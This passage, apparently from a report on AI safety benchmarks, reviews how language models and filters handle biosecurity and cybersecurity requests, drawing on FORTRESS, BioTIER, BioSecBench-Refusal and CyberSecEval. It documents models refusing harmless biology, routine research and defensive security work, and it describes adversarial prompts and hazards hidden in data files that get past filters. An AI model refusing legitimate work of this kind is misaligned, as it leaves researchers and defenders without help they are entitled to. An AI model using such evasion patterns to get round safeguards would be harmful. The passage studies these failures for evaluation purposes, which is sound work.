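SOSBench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. The team, at Scale AI, wrote 500 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on a similar topic. Of the harmful prompts, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and the rest concern political violence, terrorism and crime. Knight and colleagues left out offensive cyber operations because they could not set objective thresholds of risk.

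The writers were specialists in red-teaming. They tried adversarial tactics on models from several developers and turned the ones that worked into single prompts. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that these red-teamers "lack the deep domain-specific knowledge of actual malicious actors", so most of the prompts probably came from people who were very good at getting past safeguards but were not experts in weapons or biology.

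Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes/no questions about the answer, such as whether it lists the equipment needed. Three language models judge the answer by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions that receive a "yes". These votes matched human judgements 89 per cent of the time. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model declines. The FORTRESS figures below come from the September 2025 table on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, and the overall SOSBench rate appears beside them where there is one.

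| Model | FORTRESS risk score | FORTRESS over-refusal (%) | SOSBench policy-breaking answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 | – |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 | 6.0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 2.9 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.4 | 1.2 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 | 85 |

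Differences in strictness explain part of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and refused a fifth of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 refused almost none of them and had the highest risk score. But Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, which a difference in strictness alone would not produce. Opus 4 was evidently better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

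The low over-refusal scores are less reassuring than they look because some of the harmless prompts are easy to tell from the harmful ones. In one chemistry pair, the harmful prompt asks for a laboratory protocol for a chemical weapon and the harmless one asks for a protocol for aspirin. Even a model that refuses any request containing an alarming word would answer the aspirin question. Other pairs are more alike, but the score combines both kinds. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean and English test in the same format with 1,235 harmful tasks, uses harmless counterparts that share keywords with the harmful versions, which makes it harder for a model to do well by relying on surface cues.

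FORTRESS also gives little sign that models are especially weak on science. Knight and colleagues broke down the risk scores of five open models by domain, and none scored more than five points higher on weapons than on political violence or crime. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest on weapons. Among the narrower categories, biology was hard for most models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70 on it, but the category has only 30 prompts. These results are weak evidence against the thin-coverage explanation, because red-teamers without scientific expertise might not find a weakness caused by missing expert-level examples.

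By September 2026, Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard also included models released that year. Meta's Muse Spark had a risk score of 20.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning, had 20.5, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. The best score on the chart was 8.2. The chart gives only risk scores, so it doesn't show whether newer models have become better at answering harmless prompts.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

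A model may answer SOSBench's requests because it has seen too few examples like them, or because its developer did little safety training of any kind. Its answers to the explicit biology questions help show which. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B refused only 55 and 60 per cent of those questions, so technical vocabulary can account for only part of their poor results on SOSBench. Later training can also weaken refusals. BioMistral, a model trained further on biomedical text, broke policy on 92 per cent of SOSBench's requests, more than any general-purpose model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra training eroded whatever safeguards it had.

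Missing training examples are a much more plausible explanation for Llama 3.1 405B's results. It refused every explicit biology question and resisted Scale AI's red-teamers well, so Meta had clearly trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Yet it refused only 57 per cent of SOSBench's biology requests. Alternatively, Meta may never have wanted the model to refuse some of the milder requests, such as those for unlicensed advice.

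A model may also know the relevant science without immediately recognising that a request is dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 90 per cent of the explicit questions whether or not it reasoned first, but reasoning raised its refusals of SOSBench's biology requests from 68 to 96 per cent. The model already had the knowledge it needed to spot the danger, and reasoning helped it use that knowledge. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, however, reasoning lowered refusals of explicit questions from 79 to 36 per cent and of SOSBench requests from 32 to 19 per cent. The effect presumably depends on what a model has learned to do with its reasoning.

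A model's ignorance can affect the results in the opposite direction, by making it look safer than it is. Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the same technical terms. Answers that were harmless only because the model lacked the knowledge made up between 2.5 and 9.4 per cent of the total. This method is shaky because it relies on the models' reports of their own knowledge, but their multiple-choice scores also suggest that they know a good deal.

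None of these comparisons involves changing the training data. The direct way to test whether missing examples cause the gap is to add them and retrain the model, as SafeSci and FalseReject did.

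## BioTIER: 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports how 52 models responded to 542 biology prompts that specialists wrote by hand. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the test, which comes closer than SOSBench or FORTRESS to showing how a model treats the questions a working virologist would ask. Some of the prompts are dangerous and others are harmless, so the results cover under-refusal and over-refusal in the same models.

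### How the specialists wrote the prompts

Fifteen specialists with doctorates, in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity, wrote the prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the team kept only those on which the reviewers agreed. The team then checked the prompts for gaps in topics and kinds of organism, and wrote more to fill them. Expert review guards against the labelling mistakes that generalists make, but Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that even specialists judge the threshold of risk subjectively.

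The team sorted the prompts into three sets, according to who should get an answer.

| Risk set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Knowledge that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as how to obtain dangerous pathogens | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified researchers |
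| Related biology | 144 | Harmless biology | Everyone |

The tested models could not identify who was asking, so Marshall and colleagues counted refusal as the right response to all 398 risky prompts in the first two sets.

The 144 harmless questions cover 24 themes, with six questions each. Ten themes are close-to-boundary, meaning that their topics are close to dangerous ones. Examples are the evolution of pathogens, laboratory safety rules and the diplomatic history of biological weapons. Their questions are like those in the invented example that contain an alarming word but no dangerous detail. The other 14 themes are ordinary biology, from immunology to protein engineering.

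Marshall and colleagues wanted to prevent models from passing the test by reacting to words like "weaponization". The writers therefore varied how directly a prompt states its aim, how long it is, whether it sounds academic or casual, and whether it asks for a protocol, an explanation or help with a failed experiment. Some prompts deliberately name no organism. Specialists wrote all the prompts, but not every prompt is an expert-level request. They range from a beginner's one-line question to a scenario that only an expert would describe.

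Of the 398 risky prompts in the finished set, 174 concern pathogens or toxins on official control lists. These make up 62 per cent of the dual-use prompts but only 33 per cent of the more dangerous, catastrophe-related ones. A model that refused prompts based on these names alone would therefore refuse a larger share of the dual-use prompts than of the catastrophe-related ones.

However, the harmless prompts tend to be shorter, less unusual and more conceptual than the risky ones, mainly because the close-to-boundary questions are meant to be general. If a model tended to refuse long, practical requests regardless of risk, its score would overstate how well it distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones.

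### What counts as a refusal

Marshall and colleagues tested the models between April and July 2026, generally at their highest reasoning settings. They sent each prompt as a single message, without tools. A model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so they sent each prompt ten times, which gave 5,420 responses per model.

A response counted as a refusal if the developer's system reported that it had blocked the exchange. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the response contained the specific information the prompt asked for. A partial answer counted as an answer, with or without warnings. A reply that gave only generic or related information counted as a refusal, so a model could earn credit on a dangerous prompt by giving only a general explanation. The three graders agreed about 96 per cent of the time.

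The graders did not judge whether answers were correct, so a weak model that confidently makes up a protocol looks as dangerous as a strong model that gives a working one. Marshall and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on the information a model gives away. They also didn't test longer conversations, languages other than English or attempts to get past the safeguards, all of which could make a strict model look worse.

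### How much over-refusal strictness costs

Refusal rates on the risky prompts ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other 50 models were spread across almost the whole range. Eight of Anthropic's larger models refused more than 90 per cent. Most full-size models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series refused between 65 and 75 per cent, while Mistral's models refused about 10 per cent. Refusals have risen over time in some families, such as Google's Gemini, where the 2.5 models refused roughly 9 to 12 per cent and the Gemini 3 models about 45 to 54 per cent when first tested.

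The models differed much less on the harmless questions. Most answered more than 98 per cent of them. A few, including OpenAI's o3, answered between 95 and 98 per cent, and only Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models fell clearly below that.

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two results:

$$J = (\text{share of risky prompts refused}) - (\text{share of harmless questions refused})$$

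A perfect model would have a J of 1, and a model that refused both kinds of prompt equally often would have a J of 0. The values of J below are calculated from Marshall and colleagues' figures, which give only a range for some groups of models, so J is also a range for those groups.

| Model | Risky prompts refused (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 76.3 | 0.73 |
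| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5 | 78.7 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 94.9 | 86–89 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | 80.2 | 95–98 | 0.76–0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4 | 98–100 | 0.71–0.73 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1 | 98–100 | 0.45–0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6 | 98–100 | 0.04–0.06 |

GPT-5 refused 68 percentage points more of the risky prompts than DeepSeek-V3.1 and answered at most about 2 points fewer of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused another 23 points more than GPT-5 but answered at least 21 points fewer of the harmless questions. So stricter models lose almost no harmless answers until they refuse around three-quarters of the risky prompts, and large losses appear only at the highest refusal rates. The losses vary even there, since Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many risky prompts as Sonnet 4.6 and answered at least ten points more of the harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring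 Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded", which seems right.

*RefusalBench*, another test of models on biological research prompts, also found that the refusal rate alone ranks models badly. Grok 4.20 had the best J, at 0.79, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 per cent lower than earlier versions of Opus. BioTIER's figures also put Opus 4.7 behind neighbouring models, though by much less. J treats refusing a textbook question as being as bad as answering a dangerous one, but a developer worried about a pandemic would weigh the two errors differently.

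Across models, the two failures mostly trade off, as Cui and colleagues found on everyday topics. The models that answer dangerous prompts most often hardly ever refuse harmless ones, and the models that refuse many harmless questions also refuse nearly everything dangerous. This counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that the same model turns away students and helps attackers. Kimi K2.5 comes closest to doing both, since it refused fewer than 30 per cent of the risky prompts and also refused a few harmless questions.

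Stricter models refused most of the prompts that more lenient models refused, as one would expect if the models ranked the prompts by danger in roughly the same way and their developers had set different thresholds for refusal. Only 10 of the 398 risky prompts were reliably refused by all 52 models.

### Both failures in the strictest models

The averages don't show that a strict model can make both mistakes, on different topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 harmless questions in at least seven of the ten runs each, and by the same standard it failed to refuse 14 risky prompts.

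Of the 33 harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 refused, 23 were close-to-boundary, which is 38 per cent of all such questions in BioTIER. It refused five of the six on the evolution of pathogens, a theme that covers mutation, natural selection and the gradual change of viruses between seasons, all of which biology courses teach. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary but do not restrict biology in general. This is mostly true, but Sonnet 4.6 also refused 10 of the 84 ordinary biology questions, including half of those on protein engineering. With six questions to a theme, the figures for single themes are rough.

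The 14 risky prompts that Sonnet 4.6 answered are even more concentrated. Six of them belong to one catastrophe-related theme that has only 12 prompts. Marshall and colleagues don't disclose the theme's name and call it CA-1.

| Model | Risky prompts answered (of 398) | Of these, in theme CA-1 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 10 |
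| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 10 |

These were the four strictest models, and the theme made up 42 to 45 per cent of their misses. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 10 of the 12 prompts in CA-1 but only 12 of the other 386 risky prompts. GPT-5 and o3 answered nine of the 12, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. Answering all 12 means little for a lenient model such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which answers nearly everything, but the 36 also include o4-mini, which refused 72 per cent of the risky prompts overall.

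Sonnet 4.6 refuses textbook questions about evolution but answers half the questions in a theme that specialists consider potentially catastrophic. Strictness alone doesn't explain this, but missing training examples would explain it well, especially if several developers overlooked the same theme when choosing which requests to collect.

The developers might instead have considered the theme and decided that models could safely answer it. SecureBio developed its classification with outside groups, including the research institute RAND, but developers can disagree with it. Still, Sonnet 4.6 refused half of the prompts and answered the other half, which does not look like a settled decision. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers made one while the theme is secret.

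### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 per cent of the risky prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, refused 28.1 per cent. Anthropic had given Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4, extra protections for biology. Model size may explain some of the difference, since GPT-5 mini also refused far fewer prompts than GPT-5, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 60 points.

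With reasoning, Sonnet 4 was among the safest models on SOSBench's biology requests, yet it answered about 300 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts. BioTIER's standard is stricter, because any substantive answer counts against the model. Anthropic may also have been willing to let Sonnet 4 answer most of the dual-use set. But that set has only 149 prompts, so even if Sonnet 4 answered all of them, it also answered about 150 of the 249 catastrophe-related ones.

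The wording probably explains much of the gap. SOSBench requests often state a harmful aim openly and include a technical term, whereas BioTIER prompts can read like questions from a colleague. Sonnet 4's refusal training apparently prepared it for the first kind but much less well for the second. The gap is the closest thing in BioTIER to direct evidence of thin coverage, although Anthropic has not published the training data that would confirm it.

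### Whether skill or detail made a difference

Marshall and colleagues had Google's Gemini models score every BioTIER prompt for skill, detail, creativity and practicality. These scores could show whether models refuse an expert's version of a dangerous question less often than a beginner's, but the paper reports only how the scores relate to the differences between models, not refusal rates at each level of skill.

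Marshall and colleagues used principal component analysis, which condenses each model's 542 refusal rates into a few numbers that capture most of the variation. The first number accounts for 61 per cent of the variation and reflects how often a model refuses. The second accounts for 10 per cent and reflects which prompts it refuses. A prompt's contribution to the second number correlates with how practical or conceptual the prompt is, at 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do. That is consistent with the refusals of textbook evolution.

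The correlation with skill was −0.06, too small to distinguish from chance, and those with detail and creativity were only slightly larger. These results provide little evidence about thin coverage, because the method compares models with one another. Its standard form first subtracts each prompt's average refusal rate across all the models, so if all 52 were equally bad at refusing experts' prompts, the subtraction would hide that weakness. The correlation with practicality is hard to interpret too, because the harmless questions are also more conceptual. Comparing refusal rates for novice and expert prompts on the same theme would be much more informative, and SecureBio already has the data.

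### How the safeguards changed within weeks

Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on 2 July 2026, five to seven weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its score on the harmless questions had changed by no more than about 2 points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter, whereas none had in May, so the increase evidently came from a change Google made to the system around the model.

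The scores of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 fell instead, from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95 per cent. Because a model's score can change this much without a change of name, SecureBio runs a public tracker of BioTIER results. It also reports them on a dashboard that it updates as new models come out. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in late June, refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones.

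Gemini's improvement shows that the trade-off seen across models is not fixed, but BioTIER can detect only some mistaken refusals. Its harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, so a filter that blocked researchers' detailed questions about their own experiments might hardly affect the score. SecureBio's report on an unreleased model gives some reason to suspect this. It notes that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35 and 90 per cent of SecureBio's test questions on human pathology and molecular biology, although GPT-5.4 had answered at least 98 per cent of BioTIER's harmless questions. Some of SecureBio's questions concern dangerous organisms, so not all of these refusals are mistakes. Multi-step research tasks for AI agents are a better test of how models treat harmless expert work.

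### Why the prompts stay secret

Marshall and colleagues publish nine example prompts, and organisations with a record in AI safety research can apply for access to the full set. Wintermute and colleagues also restrict access to their 107 agent tasks and have published only two paired examples, in line with what they call accepted biosecurity practice.

The catastrophe-related prompts are not published in full because they would give attackers a list of questions worth asking, compiled by specialists. The name of the CA-1 theme is withheld because it would point attackers to a subject on which almost any model will help. This secrecy offers limited protection, because the model with the fewest refusals already answers 95 per cent of the risky prompts, whether or not the person asking has seen BioTIER.

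The secrecy also keeps specialist examples out of open datasets. Anyone who builds a filter or an open model from public data still has to rely on requests like those Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022. The best open-weight model on BioTIER, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 per cent of the risky prompts, but the lack of open data is probably not the main reason it didn't refuse more. OpenAI has its own private data, and developers of open-weight models can't rely on filters, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

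Developers who get access can't just train on the prompts either, because a test loses its value once a model has learned the answers. SecureBio has kept back another set of prompts to detect such training. A developer can use BioTIER to find a gap in its training data, but needs specialists or another source of realistic requests to fill it. The developer could start from the paper's public list of 53 themes, each with a short description.

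The same restriction applies to the 144 harmless questions, which carry no comparable risk. Publishing them would let outside biologists judge whether Sonnet 4.6 was wrong to refuse 33 of them, and would give developers of open models some training examples close to the boundary. SecureBio would then have to write replacement questions for the test.

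## BioSecBench-Refusal: routine research refused more often than hidden hazards

BioTIER sends a model single messages, but biologists also use models as agents that open data files, run programs and work through many steps. A refusal at one step can stop the whole job. Wintermute and colleagues built BioSecBench-Refusal to measure refusals in this kind of work. Most systems refused legitimate research more often than tasks that concealed a biological hazard, whereas the models tested on BioTIER refused risky prompts more often than harmless ones.

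### Routine tasks and hidden hazards

Fourteen specialists in fields from virology to plant biology wrote the 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

One routine task supplies the structure of a cobra toxin and asks for small proteins that would bind to it, as researchers do when they develop antivenoms. Its hazardous counterpart asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent has to examine an attached file to find out that the protein is a toxin. The training data in the invented example lacks both kinds of request, harmless ones with alarming words and dangerous ones without them.

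A specialist could recognise the dangerous request in the invented example by reading it, but that isn't possible here because the hazard is in the data, not the wording. The hazardous tasks therefore test technical skill as well as caution. An agent may miss a hazard because its training never covered such cases, because it can't identify the protein, or because it never checks.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. Eight used Anthropic's models, four OpenAI's, two xAI's and two Google's. Each combination attempted every task three times, and 4,627 of the 5,136 runs produced a result that the team could score. Runs that produced nothing counted as not refused, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher.

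### Both failures in one system

The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of those with hidden hazards. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both, but still failed to refuse at least 38 per cent of the hazardous tasks.

Routine tasks were refused more often partly because the specialists wrote them with many words that might set off a safeguard, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", and kept the obvious words out of the hazardous tasks. The refusal rates therefore don't estimate how often working biologists are refused or how often an attacker would succeed.

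There is also no agreement on whether an agent should refuse the routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues say that an ideal agent might refuse some of them, and that a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should have different standards. But they point out that refusing these tasks is stricter than the policy of the journals that published the underlying methods. The journals' policy is a reasonable benchmark, but a journal only describes a method, whereas an agent carries out part of the work.

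Most of the benchmark's lead authors also have a stake in the question, because they work at American Wetware and LatchBio, two companies involved in AI for biology. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes using leading models for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration".

### Surface cues or strict developers

Across the 16 combinations, the refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals of both kinds of task have a single trigger, the surface text of the request. The hazardous tasks avoid alarming words but still contain technical phrases, such as "protein expression", that a filter might associate with risk.

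The correlation only weakly supports this. If some developers were stricter than others, their systems would refuse more of both kinds of task, which would also make the two rates rise together. The 16 combinations are not independent either, because half come from Anthropic and the same model often appears twice with different agent software.

*RefusalBench* uses matched sets of three prompts that ask for the same protein-design work on targets of increasing official risk. With task type and risk level held constant, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other developers' models. The uncertainty is wide, from about 6 to 78 times, because the comparison includes only four Anthropic models. A difference of that size between developers could produce most of the correlation by itself.

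However, strictness doesn't explain why the routine tasks were refused more often. A strict threshold on a good measure of danger would still block the hazardous tasks first, but nearly every combination refused more of the routine ones.

The same Anthropic models refused dangerous prompts more often than harmless ones when the danger was in the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all of RefusalBench's high-risk prompts and 32 per cent of its harmless ones. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 104 pairs of biology prompts, each with one harmless and one adversarially worded version. Anthropic's service refused 92 of the adversarial prompts and 31 of the harmless ones. RefusalBench assigns risk levels according to official lists of organisms and toxins, so a filter that only recognised their names would do very well on it. That filter would have little to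 detect in BioSecBench-Refusal, where the names are hidden in files.

The results by biosafety level also fit this account. The levels set the precautions a laboratory needs, from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for the most dangerous pathogens. The gap between refusals of routine and hazardous tasks widened from level 1 to level 3, and level 4 had too few tasks to judge. At level 3, routine tasks are likely to name a feared organism that hazardous tasks conceal. A developer might also have chosen to block most work on such organisms for unverified users, but a filter based only on wording would apply that policy to the wrong tasks.

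Anthropic's models evidently respond to the kind of work requested as well as to the organism. In RefusalBench's harmless prompts, which all concern human proteins without safety flags, they refused 10 per cent of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. The difference may reflect a judgement about which results someone could misuse, or a reaction to words such as "design". RefusalBench doesn't test reworded prompts, which could distinguish these explanations.

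### Classifiers that could see the data

A filter may miss a hidden hazard because it doesn't receive the data file. In August 2026, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* examined this, though only with openly available classifiers. It pasted the contents of the data files into the text of 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from the benchmark, then checked whether six classifiers would block each request.

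| Classifier | Hazardous tasks flagged (%) | Routine tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76 | 55 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24 | 28 |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24 | more than 50 |
| Nemotron | 9 | 12 |

Three of these four flagged routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral, scores how dangerous each request is. A randomly chosen hazardous task outscored a randomly chosen routine one only 41 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

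The routine tasks that the classifiers refused most often contained the name of a disease or hazard. Five of the six classifiers blocked a project on malaria control, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4, the best of them, used its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times on routine tasks and only 3 times on hazardous ones. It caught most of the hazards under a category for the abuse of code, probably because the requests contained scripts or sequence data. A classifier can therefore have a good detection rate without recognising why the requests it flags are dangerous.

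LatchBio suspects that the classifiers learned to link disease names with danger from the general text on which their underlying models were first trained. If so, the link did not come from refusal training data, although suitable examples there might still correct it. LatchBio did not test this directly by replacing the disease names and rerunning the tasks. Most of these classifiers were built for general harms, not biology, and none is known to be the filter used with the commercial models. The results show that classifiers can behave as Wintermute and colleagues suggest, but not whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's do.

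### Filter refusals and trained refusals

Most of the refusals came from filters, and a model can decline only the tasks that its filter lets through. If $F$ is the share of tasks that the filter blocks and $M$ is the share of the remaining tasks that the model declines, then

$$\text{total refusals} = F + (1-F)\,M$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 44 per cent of the routine tasks. A filter blocked 40 per cent, and the model refused another 4 per cent after reasoning about them. Only 60 per cent of the tasks reached the model, so $M$, the share of those that it refused, was about 7 per cent. The model's refusal training caused little trouble for legitimate research.

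The evidence on Anthropic also points to a filter. In RefusalBench, 99.8 per cent of its models' refusals gave the same reason, which suggests they came from a few standard messages. Mahato found that Anthropic's service refused 33 per cent of another set of legitimate biology questions with Claude Opus 4.8 and 32 per cent with the smaller Sonnet 4.6. A shared filter would produce similar rates for different models. Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none of these questions.

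LatchBio notes that a developer may block a request after screening it, monitoring signals inside the model or checking the answer before the user sees it, and that outsiders see the same kind of block in each case. BioSecBench-Refusal therefore mostly tests these combined systems, and it provides much less evidence of what the models themselves learned from their refusal training data.

### Judging a task instead of doing it

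Wintermute and colleagues also told the agents that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, and asked them to accept or refuse it and explain why. To count as correct on a hazardous task, an agent had to refuse and name at least one risk that a human reviewer had identified.

GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks when judging them, and 13 per cent when doing them. With 46 tasks and three runs each, that is an increase from 18 refused runs to between 20 and 27. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, because the filters blocked so many requests that few runs tested the model's own judgement.

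The change also made GPT-5.5 refuse more legitimate work. In one of its two combinations, the filter again blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, but the model now refused another 20 per cent, which is a third of the tasks that reached it. It had refused about 7 per cent of the tasks that reached it when it was only doing the work. Asking a model to look for danger seems to raise refusals of both routine and hazardous tasks, and these results don't show that it became better at telling them apart.

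OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that writes out its reasoning, shows a similar pattern. Its reasoning was longer when it decided to block a task. On hazardous tasks, the median was 343 words when it correctly blocked them and 141 when it wrongly allowed them. On routine tasks, the median was 321 words when it wrongly blocked them and 202 when it correctly allowed them. It blocked the malaria project even though its reasoning identified the work as defensive. For most of the hazardous tasks, it accepted the innocent description, in one case without analysing the data that would have contradicted it.

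*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what agents can do in biology, includes a task whose wording deliberately conceals a harmful purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it in every run. This is only one task, but it shows that models sometimes refuse harmful requests that contain no openly harmful language.

### Grok 4.6

In LatchBio's tests, a newer model, xAI's Grok 4.6, did much better by examining the tasks itself. Nearly all its refusals came from the model rather than a filter. Grok compared the stated purpose of a task with the files supplied, and refused when they conflicted. It also based its decisions on what the work would produce, so it helped to neutralise a toxin but declined to redesign one. Its results were similar across biosafety levels, unlike those of the earlier systems.

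xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 per cent of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones, and that no other model LatchBio tested exceeded 50 per cent on both. Grok 4.6 still missed two in five hidden hazards and left about a third of the legitimate work undone. xAI has an interest in publicising the result, but the figures are LatchBio's, and they show that a system can improve on the earlier pattern by reasoning about the data, which gives it information that screening the request's wording cannot.

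LatchBio reports that an earlier version of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse, so xAI must have changed something. In its announcement, xAI mentions refusal training that teaches the model to infer the intent and risk of a task, but does not describe the training examples. LatchBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the company's benchmarks as tools that AI developers use both to evaluate and to train models. If xAI trained Grok on tasks like those in BioSecBench-Refusal, the improvement would be good evidence that missing examples had been part of the problem, but the score would overstate how well Grok handles unfamiliar kinds of hazards.

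## Cyber security: refusals of defensive work

The hazardous tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal had the danger hidden in a data file, where a careful agent could find it. In cyber security, often neither the request nor the files show whether the request is harmful. A company's security team and an intruder may ask, in the same words, how a malicious program keeps running after a restart or which machines on a network accept connections. The work is legitimate if the owner of the systems has authorised it and usually a crime if not.

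In the invented example, feature D of the request determined whether it was harmful, but here the right label depends on the sender. If 95 of every 100 people who send a request are defenders, a model that sees only the text must either refuse 95 legitimate users or help 5 attackers, and more examples of the request can't change that. A specialist can estimate how much the answer would help an attacker and how badly defenders need it, but choosing the label is then a policy decision. Dual-use biology has the same problem. However, Marshall and colleagues thought that almost nobody should get answers to BioTIER's most dangerous prompts, whereas security professionals work with attack techniques every day. The early public data don't help either, because the red-teamers Anthropic hired in 2022 hardly asked about code.

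### Meta's false refusal rate

Meta's first CyberSecEval, a set of security tests released in December 2023, included requests for help with ten kinds of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A second language model judged whether the answers would help with the attack. Like SOSBench, the test could not measure over-refusal.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, therefore added a set of borderline prompts, harmless requests about security that a model could mistake for malicious ones. They used them to measure a false refusal rate:

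$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused because they look unsafe}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

Several models refused less than 15 per cent of the defensive requests, but CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for programming, refused 70 per cent. The same model had refused attack requests about as reliably as the best models tested, and much more reliably than the smaller CodeLlama models, so a developer who ran only the attack test would have counted it as a success.

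The average share of attack requests that models complied with fell from 52 per cent in the first version of CyberSecEval to 28 per cent in the second, although the models tested were not all the same. In the first version, models helped much more often with finding and surveying machines on a network than with avoiding detection or running hostile code, but that gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 10 in the second. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models recognise more kinds of attack. But defenders routinely survey their own networks, so some of the new refusals probably affected them.

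The false refusal rate depends on judging correctly which prompts are harmless, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that many security prompts are ambiguous. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, notes that Bhatt and colleagues reported no figure for agreement between raters. A rate of 70 per cent is a failure by almost any standard, but at 10 or 15 per cent, some of the refusals counted as false may involve prompts on which security experts would disagree.

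### Students defending live systems

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Their requests are useful for measuring over-refusal because the organisers have authorised the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-message conversations from the competition. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. The study is still one of the few with requests from people doing real defensive work.

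The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 and Llama 6.6. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer's settings) at 43.8 per cent, followed by malware analysis at 34.3, vulnerability assessment at 22.7 and incident response at 18.9. The models refused no log analysis requests, which share little vocabulary with attacks.

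Campbell and colleagues also sorted the requests by whether they contained any of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and by whether the student mentioned authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team.

| Requests | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
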